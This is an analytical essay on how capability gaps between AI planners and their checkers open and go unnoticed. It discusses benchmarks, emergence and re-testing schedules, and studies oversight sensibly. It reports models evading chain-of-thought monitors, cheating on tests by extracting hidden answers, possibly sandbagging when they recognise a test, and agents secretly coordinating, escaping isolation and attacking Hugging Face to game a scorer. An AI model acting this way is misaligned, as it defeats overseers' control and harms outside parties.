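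From his own use and other people's reports, thezvi judged GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. One would expect this from a model that had learned its grader's weaknesses, but the evidence is indirect and only an impression.

OpenAI also monitors its models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evades this monitoring better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's system card (a document about a model's tests and risks), as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If OpenAI used the same monitor for both models, the gap between the monitor and the model it checks grew with the upgrade, even though the two models scored similarly on most alignment tests.

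### Unreleased and restricted models

Some of the most capable systems are not available to everyone. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to cybersecurity defenders first, with wider access planned, much as Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic now offers the same underlying model as both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and is open to all paying subscribers, while organisations have to apply to use Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical research. Fable and Mythos users therefore have about the same capability in ordinary office work but may have very different capabilities in hacking.

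Other models stay inside the company. In October 2026, OpenAI published mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Outside mathematicians could check the proofs, but they couldn't give the model other problems, and the finished manuscripts don't show how often it failed. OpenAI also used GPT-6.2 Astra internally, and calls it the first model it has deployed externally that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. That wording leaves open whether an internal model met the threshold earlier.

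Public indices are little help in measuring the current gaps. Epoch AI's table lists AI Co-Mathematician, an unreleased Google DeepMind system from May 2026, without a score, because Epoch needs results from at least four benchmarks to calculate one.

The developer is in the best position to know how far its unreleased model is ahead of a released one, because it can run both on the same tests. Outside evaluators can sometimes do this too. AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, and Google says it worked with the US government on pre-release testing. But evaluators see only the models a company chooses to give them. A rival company, a customer, or the owner of an agent that has to bargain with the unreleased model will usually know much less.

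Outsiders can roughly estimate the gap between a company's internal and public models after a release. Just before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, its best public model on the Artificial Analysis index was Opus 5.5, which scored 59. Fable 5.2 scored 65, so Anthropic must have had a model at least 6 points better than any its customers could use. The same calculation gives 5 points for OpenAI, from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, and 9 for Google, from Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon. These are minimums, because each company may already have had an even better model. The gaps are about as large as those between the three companies' best public models, so their internal models may rank differently.

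### Equal copies with unequal resources

Even a company that uses the same model as planner and checker can create a large gap by giving the two copies different budgets. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort, which cost $0.98 per task, and 58 at maximum effort, which cost $10.04 per task.

This gap is slightly larger than the 22 points between Opus and Haiku when both run at maximum effort. At low effort, Opus scores one point below Haiku at maximum effort. A company might set its planner to maximum effort and its checker to low effort to save money on checking, which produces nothing it can sell. Its checker would then be about as capable as the smallest model at maximum effort.

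Other models show gaps similar to Opus's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 29 points between its lowest and highest settings, and GPT-6.1 Sol gained 20. Sol gained only 10 on the previous version of the index, so extra computing seems to matter more on harder tests. If hidden faults are also hard to find, a low computing budget may hurt a model's performance more when it checks for them than when it does routine work.

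The company could buy about ten low-effort reviews for the price of one at maximum effort, though copies of one model may all miss the same faults.

The number of copies matters too. If all 1,000 subagents in Anthropic's experiment had worked for the full eight days, they would have done 192,000 hours of work. A single reviewer that could check an hour's work in six minutes would need 19,200 hours, or more than two years, so the company would need 100 reviewers to finish in eight days. According to thezvi, customers can also run Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times its normal speed for twice the price, so one copy could act faster than another copy could check it.

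### Comparing these gaps with measured tolerances

Epoch AI's index covers some of the pairs that researchers have tested, which allows a limited comparison using results from the debate experiments by Elasky and colleagues and from *When LLM Agents Negotiate*.

| Stronger and weaker model | Gap on Epoch's index | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 5.4 points | A critic improved the judge's score by 16 points |
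| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 5.7 points | A critic improved the judge's score by 14 points |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini | 8.1 points | The stronger model won a larger share in bargaining |

The average gap of 8 points between open and closed models is almost the same as the gap in the bargaining experiment. An owner who used an open model to negotiate with a leading closed one could plausibly get a somewhat worse deal, though patience and instructions could matter more than the gap. GPT-5.4 and its mini version are 7.4 points apart, a larger gap than either of the two at which Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped. A mini model might still work as the judge. The study tested the critic at those two gaps only on logic puzzles, and it did not find a gap at which the critic stopped helping.

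Engels and colleagues' game results look easier to apply, because they also used Arena's ratings. In their four games, oversight succeeded between 9% and 52% of the time when the checked system was rated 400 points above its overseer. In the week to 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's ranking with 1527 points, and the highest-rated Chinese model, Kimi K3, had 1488. This 39-point gap is less than a tenth of the gap in the games.

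However, Arena ratings no longer separate the best models well. Claude Opus 4.6 (from February), Fable 5.1 and the new Fable 5.2 all had a rating of 1503, although Epoch's index puts Fable 5.1 about 9 points above Opus 4.6. Users may like the everyday answers of Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.1 equally, but we would still know little about whether Opus 4.6 could find a fault that Fable 5.1 had hidden.

A limit on training steps, or on how far training may move a model's answers, does not convert into points on a capability index. A developer would also need to know how capable its reward model is.

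None of these experiments closely matches the gaps inside the newest model families either. The nearest case to Haiku checking Fable may be the one where Gemma-3-4B, the small open model, judged debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and became less accurate after reading them. But Haiku 5.5 is a much newer model, so that result may not apply to it.

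## How fast a gap can open

A gap that a checker can tolerate in January may grow too wide by June. Anyone who relies on a stated tolerance therefore needs gaps to widen slowly enough for tests to catch them in time. Whether they do depends on how fast AI systems improve, and on whether they improve steadily or in jumps.

### Trend rates

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The 50% horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole series from 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and about every 89 days for models released since 2024. Later estimates are slower than the 89-day rate. In May 2026, the UK's AISI estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, and in June Anthropic gave a figure of roughly four months. Epoch AI's index rises by 14 to 15 points a year.

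If a horizon doubles every d days, then over t days it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d)

| Time between tests | Doubling every 196 days | Every four months | Every 89 days | Gain on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | About 1 point |
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.0 times | About 3.5 points |
| 6 months | 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 4.1 times | About 7 points |
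| 12 months | 3.6 times | 8 times | 17 times | 14 to 15 points |

Suppose a developer tests a planner and its checker together every six months, and only the planner improves in between. By the next test, the planner's horizon will be about 2.8 times as long if it doubles every four months, and about 4 times as long if it doubles every 89 days. To keep the horizon from growing by more than half between tests, the developer would have to test every 71 days at the slower rate and every 52 days at the faster one. A gain of 7 points on Epoch's index is nearly the whole difference between GPT-5.4 and its mini version.

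The two measures roughly agree. About 5 index points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon, so 14 to 15 points a year means nearly three doublings a year, or one about every four months.

Part of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the models were mostly the same. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which steepened the trend. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. METR's interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days, so growth over six months could be by a factor of 2.2 to 3.3.

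The rate may also change. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates tenfold growth a year from METR's update and predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) uses a sizeable share of developers' computing power. Doubling every four months is eightfold growth a year, so any slowdown so far is small.

These rates describe the industry's best models, averaged over many releases, but a customer gets the progress in steps. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon 2.5 times as long as that of Opus 4.5. A company that switched its planner from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 therefore got in one day the progress that would take nearly four months at the 89-day rate.

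### Leaps on a single skill

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments that a model has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the setup that the foundation uses to compare models on equal terms. At its usual pace, Epoch's index would have risen by about 7 points in those six months.

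An index can stay smooth through a leap like this because it combines many tests. Epoch's index combines 41, and if it were a plain average, a 62-point rise on one test would lift it by only 1.5 points. Epoch uses a fitted curve instead, but a single test still has limited influence on the result.

A check may depend on the planner being weak at a skill that suddenly improves. Suppose a database company's monitoring software blocks suspicious commands, and it has worked so far because the planner could not figure out which commands trigger it. ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to this skill, working out the rules of an unfamiliar system. If the planner becomes good at this between March and September, the monitoring could fail even though the planner's overall score changes no more than usual. A planner could also improve suddenly at a skill that no check depends on, such as solving physics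 problems, and this would not put the company at risk.

The leap looks more orderly in odds. The March score of 0.50% means odds of 1 to 199. By July the odds were about 1 to 2.3, an 86-fold rise in about four months, or a doubling roughly every three weeks. From July to September they rose almost fourfold in 41 days, again doubling about every three weeks. Someone who extrapolated the earlier rate in July would have predicted a September score of between 60% and 68%, depending on which day in March they counted from. The close match may be luck, because there are only three scores and they come from different models and two companies.

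Even if the rise was steady, it was very fast. If we treat the test as the opponent in the Elo formula, the rise equals about 1,000 points in six months, two and a half times the 400-point lead in Engels and colleagues' oversight games.

### Whether abilities emerge suddenly

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such leaps are real. That year, Jason Wei and others described "emergent abilities". According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they counted an ability as emergent if models performed no better than chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond that scale. If a dangerous ability can emerge in this way, tests on the previous model would show no sign of it.

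Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the leaps come from the way researchers keep score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose a model of size s has an underlying skill

z = a log(s) + b

which rises gently as the model grows. If a benchmark records only whether z is above a pass mark, the result jumps from 0 to 1 at the size where z crosses the mark, though nothing sudden has happened to the skill.

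The same effect appears whenever an answer needs many correct parts. If a model computing a sum with a ten-digit answer has a 50% chance of getting each digit right, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 11% of the time, at 95% about 60%, and at 99% about 90%. Scoring only whole answers therefore makes steady improvement on individual digits look like almost no progress followed by a sudden jump.

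This is useful to a tester, who can look for gradual signs of an ability before it works. It is less reassuring to a developer who relies on a check. An attack that needs ten steps works only if all ten are right, so its success rate really does go from 0.1% to 60%.

The scoring explanation also doesn't cover every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two multiple-choice exams and scored them by accuracy, by the probability assigned to the correct answer, and by the Brier score, which averages the squared errors in all the probabilities. The last two scores change smoothly if the model's probabilities do. But all three began to improve only after the model's general prediction error fell below a certain point.

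*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, questions how Schaeffer and colleagues decided which results counted as emergent. In its example, four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Dividing the range of 85 points by the median step of 10 gives an emergence score of 8.5. That is below the cut-off, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump. The survey also lists tasks, such as modular arithmetic, where it argues that the leaps remain under a different metric. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues had accepted that some genuine jumps could exist. That paper reports sudden changes in several smooth measures at the same point in training.

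### Sudden gains during training

More recently, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined small open models using copies saved throughout training, mostly 1,000 updates apart. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. The probability a model gave to the right answer stayed very low for a long time, then shot up between one saved copy and the next.

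In a language model, attention heads determine which earlier text the model draws on for its next word. The jump came when the relevant heads, which had spread their attention almost evenly, began to pick out the text to copy. When the researchers transplanted the new attention patterns into the saved copy from before the jump, they recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier copy already had almost everything it needed for the skill but could not use it without those patterns.

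Christiano's scheme assumed only that one more training update doesn't make a model much better. These results don't contradict that, because a jump within 1,000 updates may still take hundreds of them. But they do affect any schedule for replacing checkers, because a single skill can go from missing to reliable in half the 2,000 updates between replacements in the earlier example. The skills in these experiments were simple, and the largest model had 410 million parameters, so skills like deception may not behave the same way. A large model also learns many small skills at different times, and together these jumps can look like a smooth curve.

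Reinforcement learning can produce a similar leap. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on puzzles written in a programming language they had invented. At first, the model could not solve any of the test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. The researchers began by giving it partial credit for each test case its program passed. This soon stopped helping, with fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs fully correct. They then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps of 768 attempts each, or roughly 350,000 attempts. Then the model found the key strategy, and its success rate climbed to nearly 100%.

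A tester examining this model at step 400 would have concluded that it couldn't do the task. Measuring partial credit would not have helped much, because the partial-credit score had levelled off long before the leap. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for such plateaus. Under the paper's assumptions, a model that trains on a mixture of easy and hard problems gets almost no useful reward from the hard ones at first. But training on the easy ones keeps improving its internal workings long after it has mastered them, until it can suddenly manage the next level of difficulty.

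The experiment by Sun and colleagues was narrow, since it used only one family of puzzles for training and the jump in ability needed a carefully chosen warm-up. The new skill also carried over poorly to problems that required a different kind of solution. But developers do train models on rewards for complete success, and a model trained against a checker gets its reward when the checker accepts its work.

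Chance also affects how fast a gap opens. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets their starting weights and the order of their training data. At many sizes the results fell into two groups: some models could add the longer numbers, and others mostly failed. The share of successes rose gradually with model size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once successes outnumbered failures. The two groups still appeared under a smooth measure of error.

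The same split appeared in language models. Researchers partly reset a model with 500 million parameters, then retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up a tenth of the text, some runs scored close to zero, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The low-scoring runs never learned to give a multiple-choice answer. A model with three times as many parameters learned this every time.

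Two models trained in the same way can differ in a particular skill. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of learning some new way to disguise faults during training, and a model that has learned it can also recognise it. If the planner and checker come from separate training runs, there is a 25% chance that the planner has the skill and the checker lacks it. If the chance of learning the skill is 90%, that chance falls to 9%. Larger models learn a given skill more reliably, so the danger is greatest for skills the models are only just able to learn. A checker copied from the planner avoids this kind of gap, but it shares the planner's blind spots.

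### Christiano and Yudkowsky on continuity

Christiano and Yudkowsky have also argued about jumps on a much larger scale. In a 2018 essay on how AI might transform the world, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that people will be trying hard to make AI useful, so before anyone builds an extremely powerful system, someone will have built a slightly worse one, because that would already be worth a lot of money. Humans did leap ahead of chimpanzees, but evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, whereas developers select AI systems for usefulness.

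Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a smooth change in a system's design can cause a sudden change in what the system does. For example, each generation of neutrons in a nuclear reactor produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999, the reaction dies out. If they produce 1,001, the original 1,000 grow to about 22 million after 10,000 generations.

In another of his examples, which is directly about checking, an AI wants to do something its operators would forbid and can hide 95% of what it does from them. It expects to be caught, so it doesn't try. A slightly better version can hide everything, so it acts. The operators get no warning from smaller incidents, even though the AI's skill at hiding grew smoothly. This applies only to an AI that has such an aim and knows it is being watched. A planner that makes honest mistakes doesn't hold them back until the checker is too weak to find them,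 so some of its subtler mistakes should be found while the gap is still growing.

Christiano expected coding assistants to start out bad and improve fairly smoothly with each year of research. He thought quick improvement was easier in areas where people hadn't spent much money. Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis on a graph of AI progress would be. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, his position is that progress may look gradual in hindsight, once one knows which metric to plot, but not as it happens.

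World output has not yet doubled within a four-year period, so their main forecasts remain untested. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns smaller changes, and for overall capability it favors Christiano. Epoch's index has climbed at a nearly steady rate since late 2024. METR's time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but their doubling time since 2024 is well under half that for the whole series. A developer who had used the old rate to set a six-month testing interval would have allowed for 1.9-fold growth between tests and seen considerably more.

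For single skills, the evidence is closer to Yudkowsky's picture. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steadily when expressed as odds, but that pattern was easy to see only after the scores were in, which is Yudkowsky's point about metrics. Christiano's exception could also explain this result, because a new test exposes a weakness that developers had not yet spent much effort on. The exception is also a problem for checks, because if getting past a checker is a skill that nobody has worked on, it should improve quickly once training begins to reward it.

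Christiano's view doesn't guarantee slow change either. He expects AI to double the speed of AI research at some point, and has suggested that the next doubling might then take six months and the one after that three. If the pattern continued, the pace would double once in the first six months and three more times in the next five and a quarter. The change would be continuous, but a developer who tested every six months would fall further behind each time. *Lossy self-improvement*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, however, argues that self-improvement won't lead to a fast takeoff. It says that AI tools are already making AI research much easier in many ways, but that the technical problems of building still larger models are formidable.

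### Gains without retraining

A gap can open in a day without any change to a model's weights. Suppose the database company lets its planner run trial queries on a copy of the database, while the checker can still only read the finished plan. By that evening, the planner can test how the database responds to unusual commands, but the checker has to rely on the planner's report of the results.

A new harness can have a small effect or a very large one. When METR moved to a new testing harness, it ran five models on the same tasks in both the old and the new. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. The uncertainty on each figure is much larger than the change, but METR found that o3 and GPT-4o had done significantly better with the old harness. On the newer task set, o3 and the two other models METR compared got almost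 the same results with both. Those harnesses were both general-purpose, whereas on ARC-AGI-3, a harness with features designed by OpenAI raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9% on the same day.

A bigger computing budget can also add more capability than a model upgrade. Raising Claude Opus 5.5 from low to maximum effort adds nearly four times as many index points as replacing it with Fable 5.2.

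Extra attempts can have the same effect. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 1% of a planner's faulty plans, and on some hard task the planner produces only faulty ones. If the planner may submit one plan, the chance that a faulty plan goes ahead is 1%. If the company allows up to 100 attempts, with revisions after each rejection, and the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance rises to 63%. It rises this much even if the planner is no good at hiding faults and can't detect them itself. If the checker always rejects the same fault, the chance rises less, but a planner that changes its plan after each rejection will move on to other kinds of fault, which the checker may accept.

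Each of these changes is deliberate, so a company could test its checker after every one and catch the resulting gaps within hours. If it tests only on a fixed schedule, it could run for months with a checker that no longer works.

### How often developers must re-test

Developers' own safety policies set some of these intervals. An earlier version of Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models required a comprehensive assessment at least every six months, according to a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, apparently by someone at the company. The comment also describes a safety buffer. The "red line" was the level of capability at which the policy required stronger protections, and the "yellow line" was a test score above which Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model had reached the red line.

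Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite, and issued version 3.1 in April. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the company now commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The new policy also includes a public list of safety goals for the coming months and years, which Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments.

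Between two Risk Reports, a model's time horizon could grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8 if it doubles every four months, or 2 to 4 if it doubles every 89 days. Anthropic can test more often than it reports. But the reports cover the risks that its models pose, and publishing them doesn't require Anthropic or its customers to test every few months whether a particular checker can still keep up with a particular planner.

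A buffer like the yellow line works only if crossing it takes longer than the time between tests. Suppose the yellow line is a 10% success rate at some dangerous task and the red line is 50%. To get from one to the other, the odds must rise from 1:9 to 1:1, which takes a little over three doublings. If they doubled every three weeks, as on ARC-AGI-3, a model would cross the whole buffer in under ten weeks. A developer who tested every three months could find the model below the yellow line at one test and past the red line at the next. If the success rate leapt after a long plateau, as Sun and colleagues saw, it would stay far below the yellow line until just before the leap.

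Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all of its public models. They also cover a model used only inside the company when Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models. If an internal model became much more capable without anyone at Anthropic noticing, the company would have no reason to include it.

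## Whether a gap would be noticed

In an experiment, Anthropic employees did not notice a capability gap that was costing them money. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how 69 of them let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for a week. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then bargained on the company's messaging system without checking back with the people they represented.

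Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model. Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, it could separate the effect of the model from the effect of having better things to sell. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that people exchanged the goods. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

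People with an Opus agent closed 2.07 more deals on average than people with a Haiku agent. For the 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through each model, Opus got $3.64 more on average, which is a lot when the median price was $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Buyers with an Opus agent also paid $2.45 less for the same item. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no detectable effect on prices, so better instructions probably wouldn't have made up for a weaker model.

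The participants then rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. They also ranked their overall results in the four markets. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus results higher. If each of the 28 had chosen by coin toss, a split at least that uneven would have come up about 35% of the time.

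This doesn't prove that people couldn't see a difference. If 61% of people really prefer what Opus gets them, a study would need about 170 participants to have an 80% chance of confirming it. But the employees had more information than most customers would, because they could compare four sets of results. Someone who sells a bike once for $38 never finds out that another agent would have got $65.

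The experiment was a pilot with volunteers from one company, and the market wasn't especially competitive. Participants weren't told which model represented them, and telling them would probably have alerted many of them to the gap. Anthropic easily found the gap once it compared prices, so the result is little evidence about whether measurement would miss one. It does show that people may not notice a gap from their own results. The database company has the same problem if it judges its checker by how smoothly things are going, because a checker that misses more faults also raises fewer alarms.

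### Test ceilings

A gap is harder to measure when both models are too good for the test. Under the formula behind Epoch AI's index, with α set to 1, two models whose capabilities differ by 2 units score 27% and 73% on a benchmark whose difficulty is halfway between them. On a benchmark whose difficulty is 5 units below the weaker model's capability, they score 99.3% and 99.9%. If that test has 100 questions, each model will usually miss at most one, so the gap will be hard to detect.

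METR's time horizons are already affected. In March 2026, METR said its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models solved more of its tasks. Correcting one mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less. An error like this distorts the measured gap between a new planner and an old checker, because it mostly affects the planner's horizon. Kinniment and colleagues report that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, even with the longer tasks in the November update.

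A test's ceiling can also make it hard to measure a gap that matters for monitoring. A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought works best when the model can't do the task without writing out its steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate of 8 minutes to an hour for the length of task Astra can do half the time without writing anything out. The range is wide because Astra came close to using up the tests. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They therefore noticed that Astra was well ahead of their forecast, but they can't say precisely how far.

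### Cheating on tests

In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends on how METR treats such attempts.

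| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is a year and a half of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest puts it more than 20 times ahead. A company that wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 could check Sol's work would learn almost nothing from this range.

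When a model cheats on a task, evaluators can't tell from that attempt whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure makes the model look weaker than it is if it could have, and counting it as a success makes the model look stronger than it is if it couldn't. Leaving such attempts out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

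METR didn't consider any of the figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. This was a reasonable way to infer the size of a gap, but inferring from the trend is least reliable when a model suddenly departs from it, which is the most important case for a safety test to catch.

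### Weak harnesses

A model can also score low because the tester hasn't brought out what it can do. Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of game-like environments, although it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each turn.

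When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI says that generic harnesses had previously caused surprisingly low scores on a public benchmark. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, also found a large effect when it tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each effort setting.

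| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness carries forward only the notes that Astra selects. The other harness also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning and summarises long records. Astra scored 34 points higher in that harness with no reasoning effort than in the standard one with maximum effort. Within the standard harness, it scored lower at low effort than at none. A tester who tried only one setting could therefore have badly misjudged Astra's ability.

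The right-hand column also shows a ceiling effect. If we treat the scores as win rates in the Elo formula, the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% would suggest a lead of about 460 points for the lower effort setting, even though the two settings hardly differ in practice.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result, and they are easy to mix up. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that news reports, including the site's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, so the gap was large, but smaller than reported.

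A company that pairs a planner with a checker may waste money on a better checker if it underestimates the one it has, but if it underestimates the planner, it may rely on a checker that can't keep up. Benchmarks can also make a model look better than it is in practice. Naam reports that the length of real tasks that models could do inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A company that relied on those extrapolations could overestimate its planner's lead over the checker.

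### Models that know they are in a test

Most tests rely on a model behaving as it does in ordinary use. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is being tested, may behave differently. METR observed substantial evaluation awareness in Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. A model with a reason to look weak could use this ability to underperform deliberately.

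Suppose a planner can get 60% of its faults past a checker, but gets only 20% past when it recognises a test. If it recognises three tests out of four, the company will measure a rate of 30% and believe that its checker catches 70% of faults, when it catches only 40% in real work. Running ten times as many tests would make the 30% figure more precise but no closer to 60%. The company would do better to make the tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work, or to check a random sample of real plans very carefully.

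METR found that Sol cheated to get higher scores, and it measured how much the cheating changed the result. It gave no such figure for evaluation awareness, which is harder to correct for because a tester can't simply remove the affected attempts.

METR found some reassurance in how obvious Sol's bad behavior was. OpenAI had detected and reported incidents of cheating and concealment, which suggested that it would also detect something worse. But METR warned that a later model with fewer visible faults might have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave better. Telling which had happened would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test doesn't provide.

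### The Hugging Face incident

When METR published this assessment on 26 June, agents inside OpenAI had been sending each other unauthorised messages for six weeks. The agents were in training runs where most were meant to work in isolation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one left a note for the others in shared internal software on 12 May, and that agents had also reached the internet without permission by 26 May. The monitoring METR had praised covered models that OpenAI's staff used in their work, whereas these agents were still in training and testing.

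An internal team saw some of this activity in late May. But the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know a message board existed or understand what the messages meant. They had the software rebuilt, which happened to erase the board, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had made a new board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

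Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, a security alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it connected them to the attack. That was 69 days after the first message and a week after the main attack.

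The attack itself went much faster. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours. Yudkowsky feared something close to this when he argued against relying on programmers to notice a gain in power and press a pause button. People would have had time to react to the signs in May, but far less once the attack began.

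OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a coordinated attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were working on a cybersecurity test and had already found a way to produce its answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept those answers.

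#### Power from numbers

An unreleased model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was behind most of the attack. OpenAI writes that the agents pooled their work and computing power, which made them far more capable than any would have been alone. Some also had much larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI gives its customers.

An invented example shows how much sharing can add. Suppose a task requires three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. An agent working alone has a one in a million chance of making all three. With 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that at least one of them makes all three is about 0.12%. But if the agents share what they find, only one agent has to make each discovery, and the chance of getting all three is over 99.99%.

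The real chances are less extreme, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same places. Still, a developer could test single agents thousands of times, see no successes, and wrongly conclude that a group of them was harmless. The calculation also depends on the agents being isolated. OpenAI believed they were isolated, so it had little reason to measure what they could do together.

#### Whether this was an unnoticed gap

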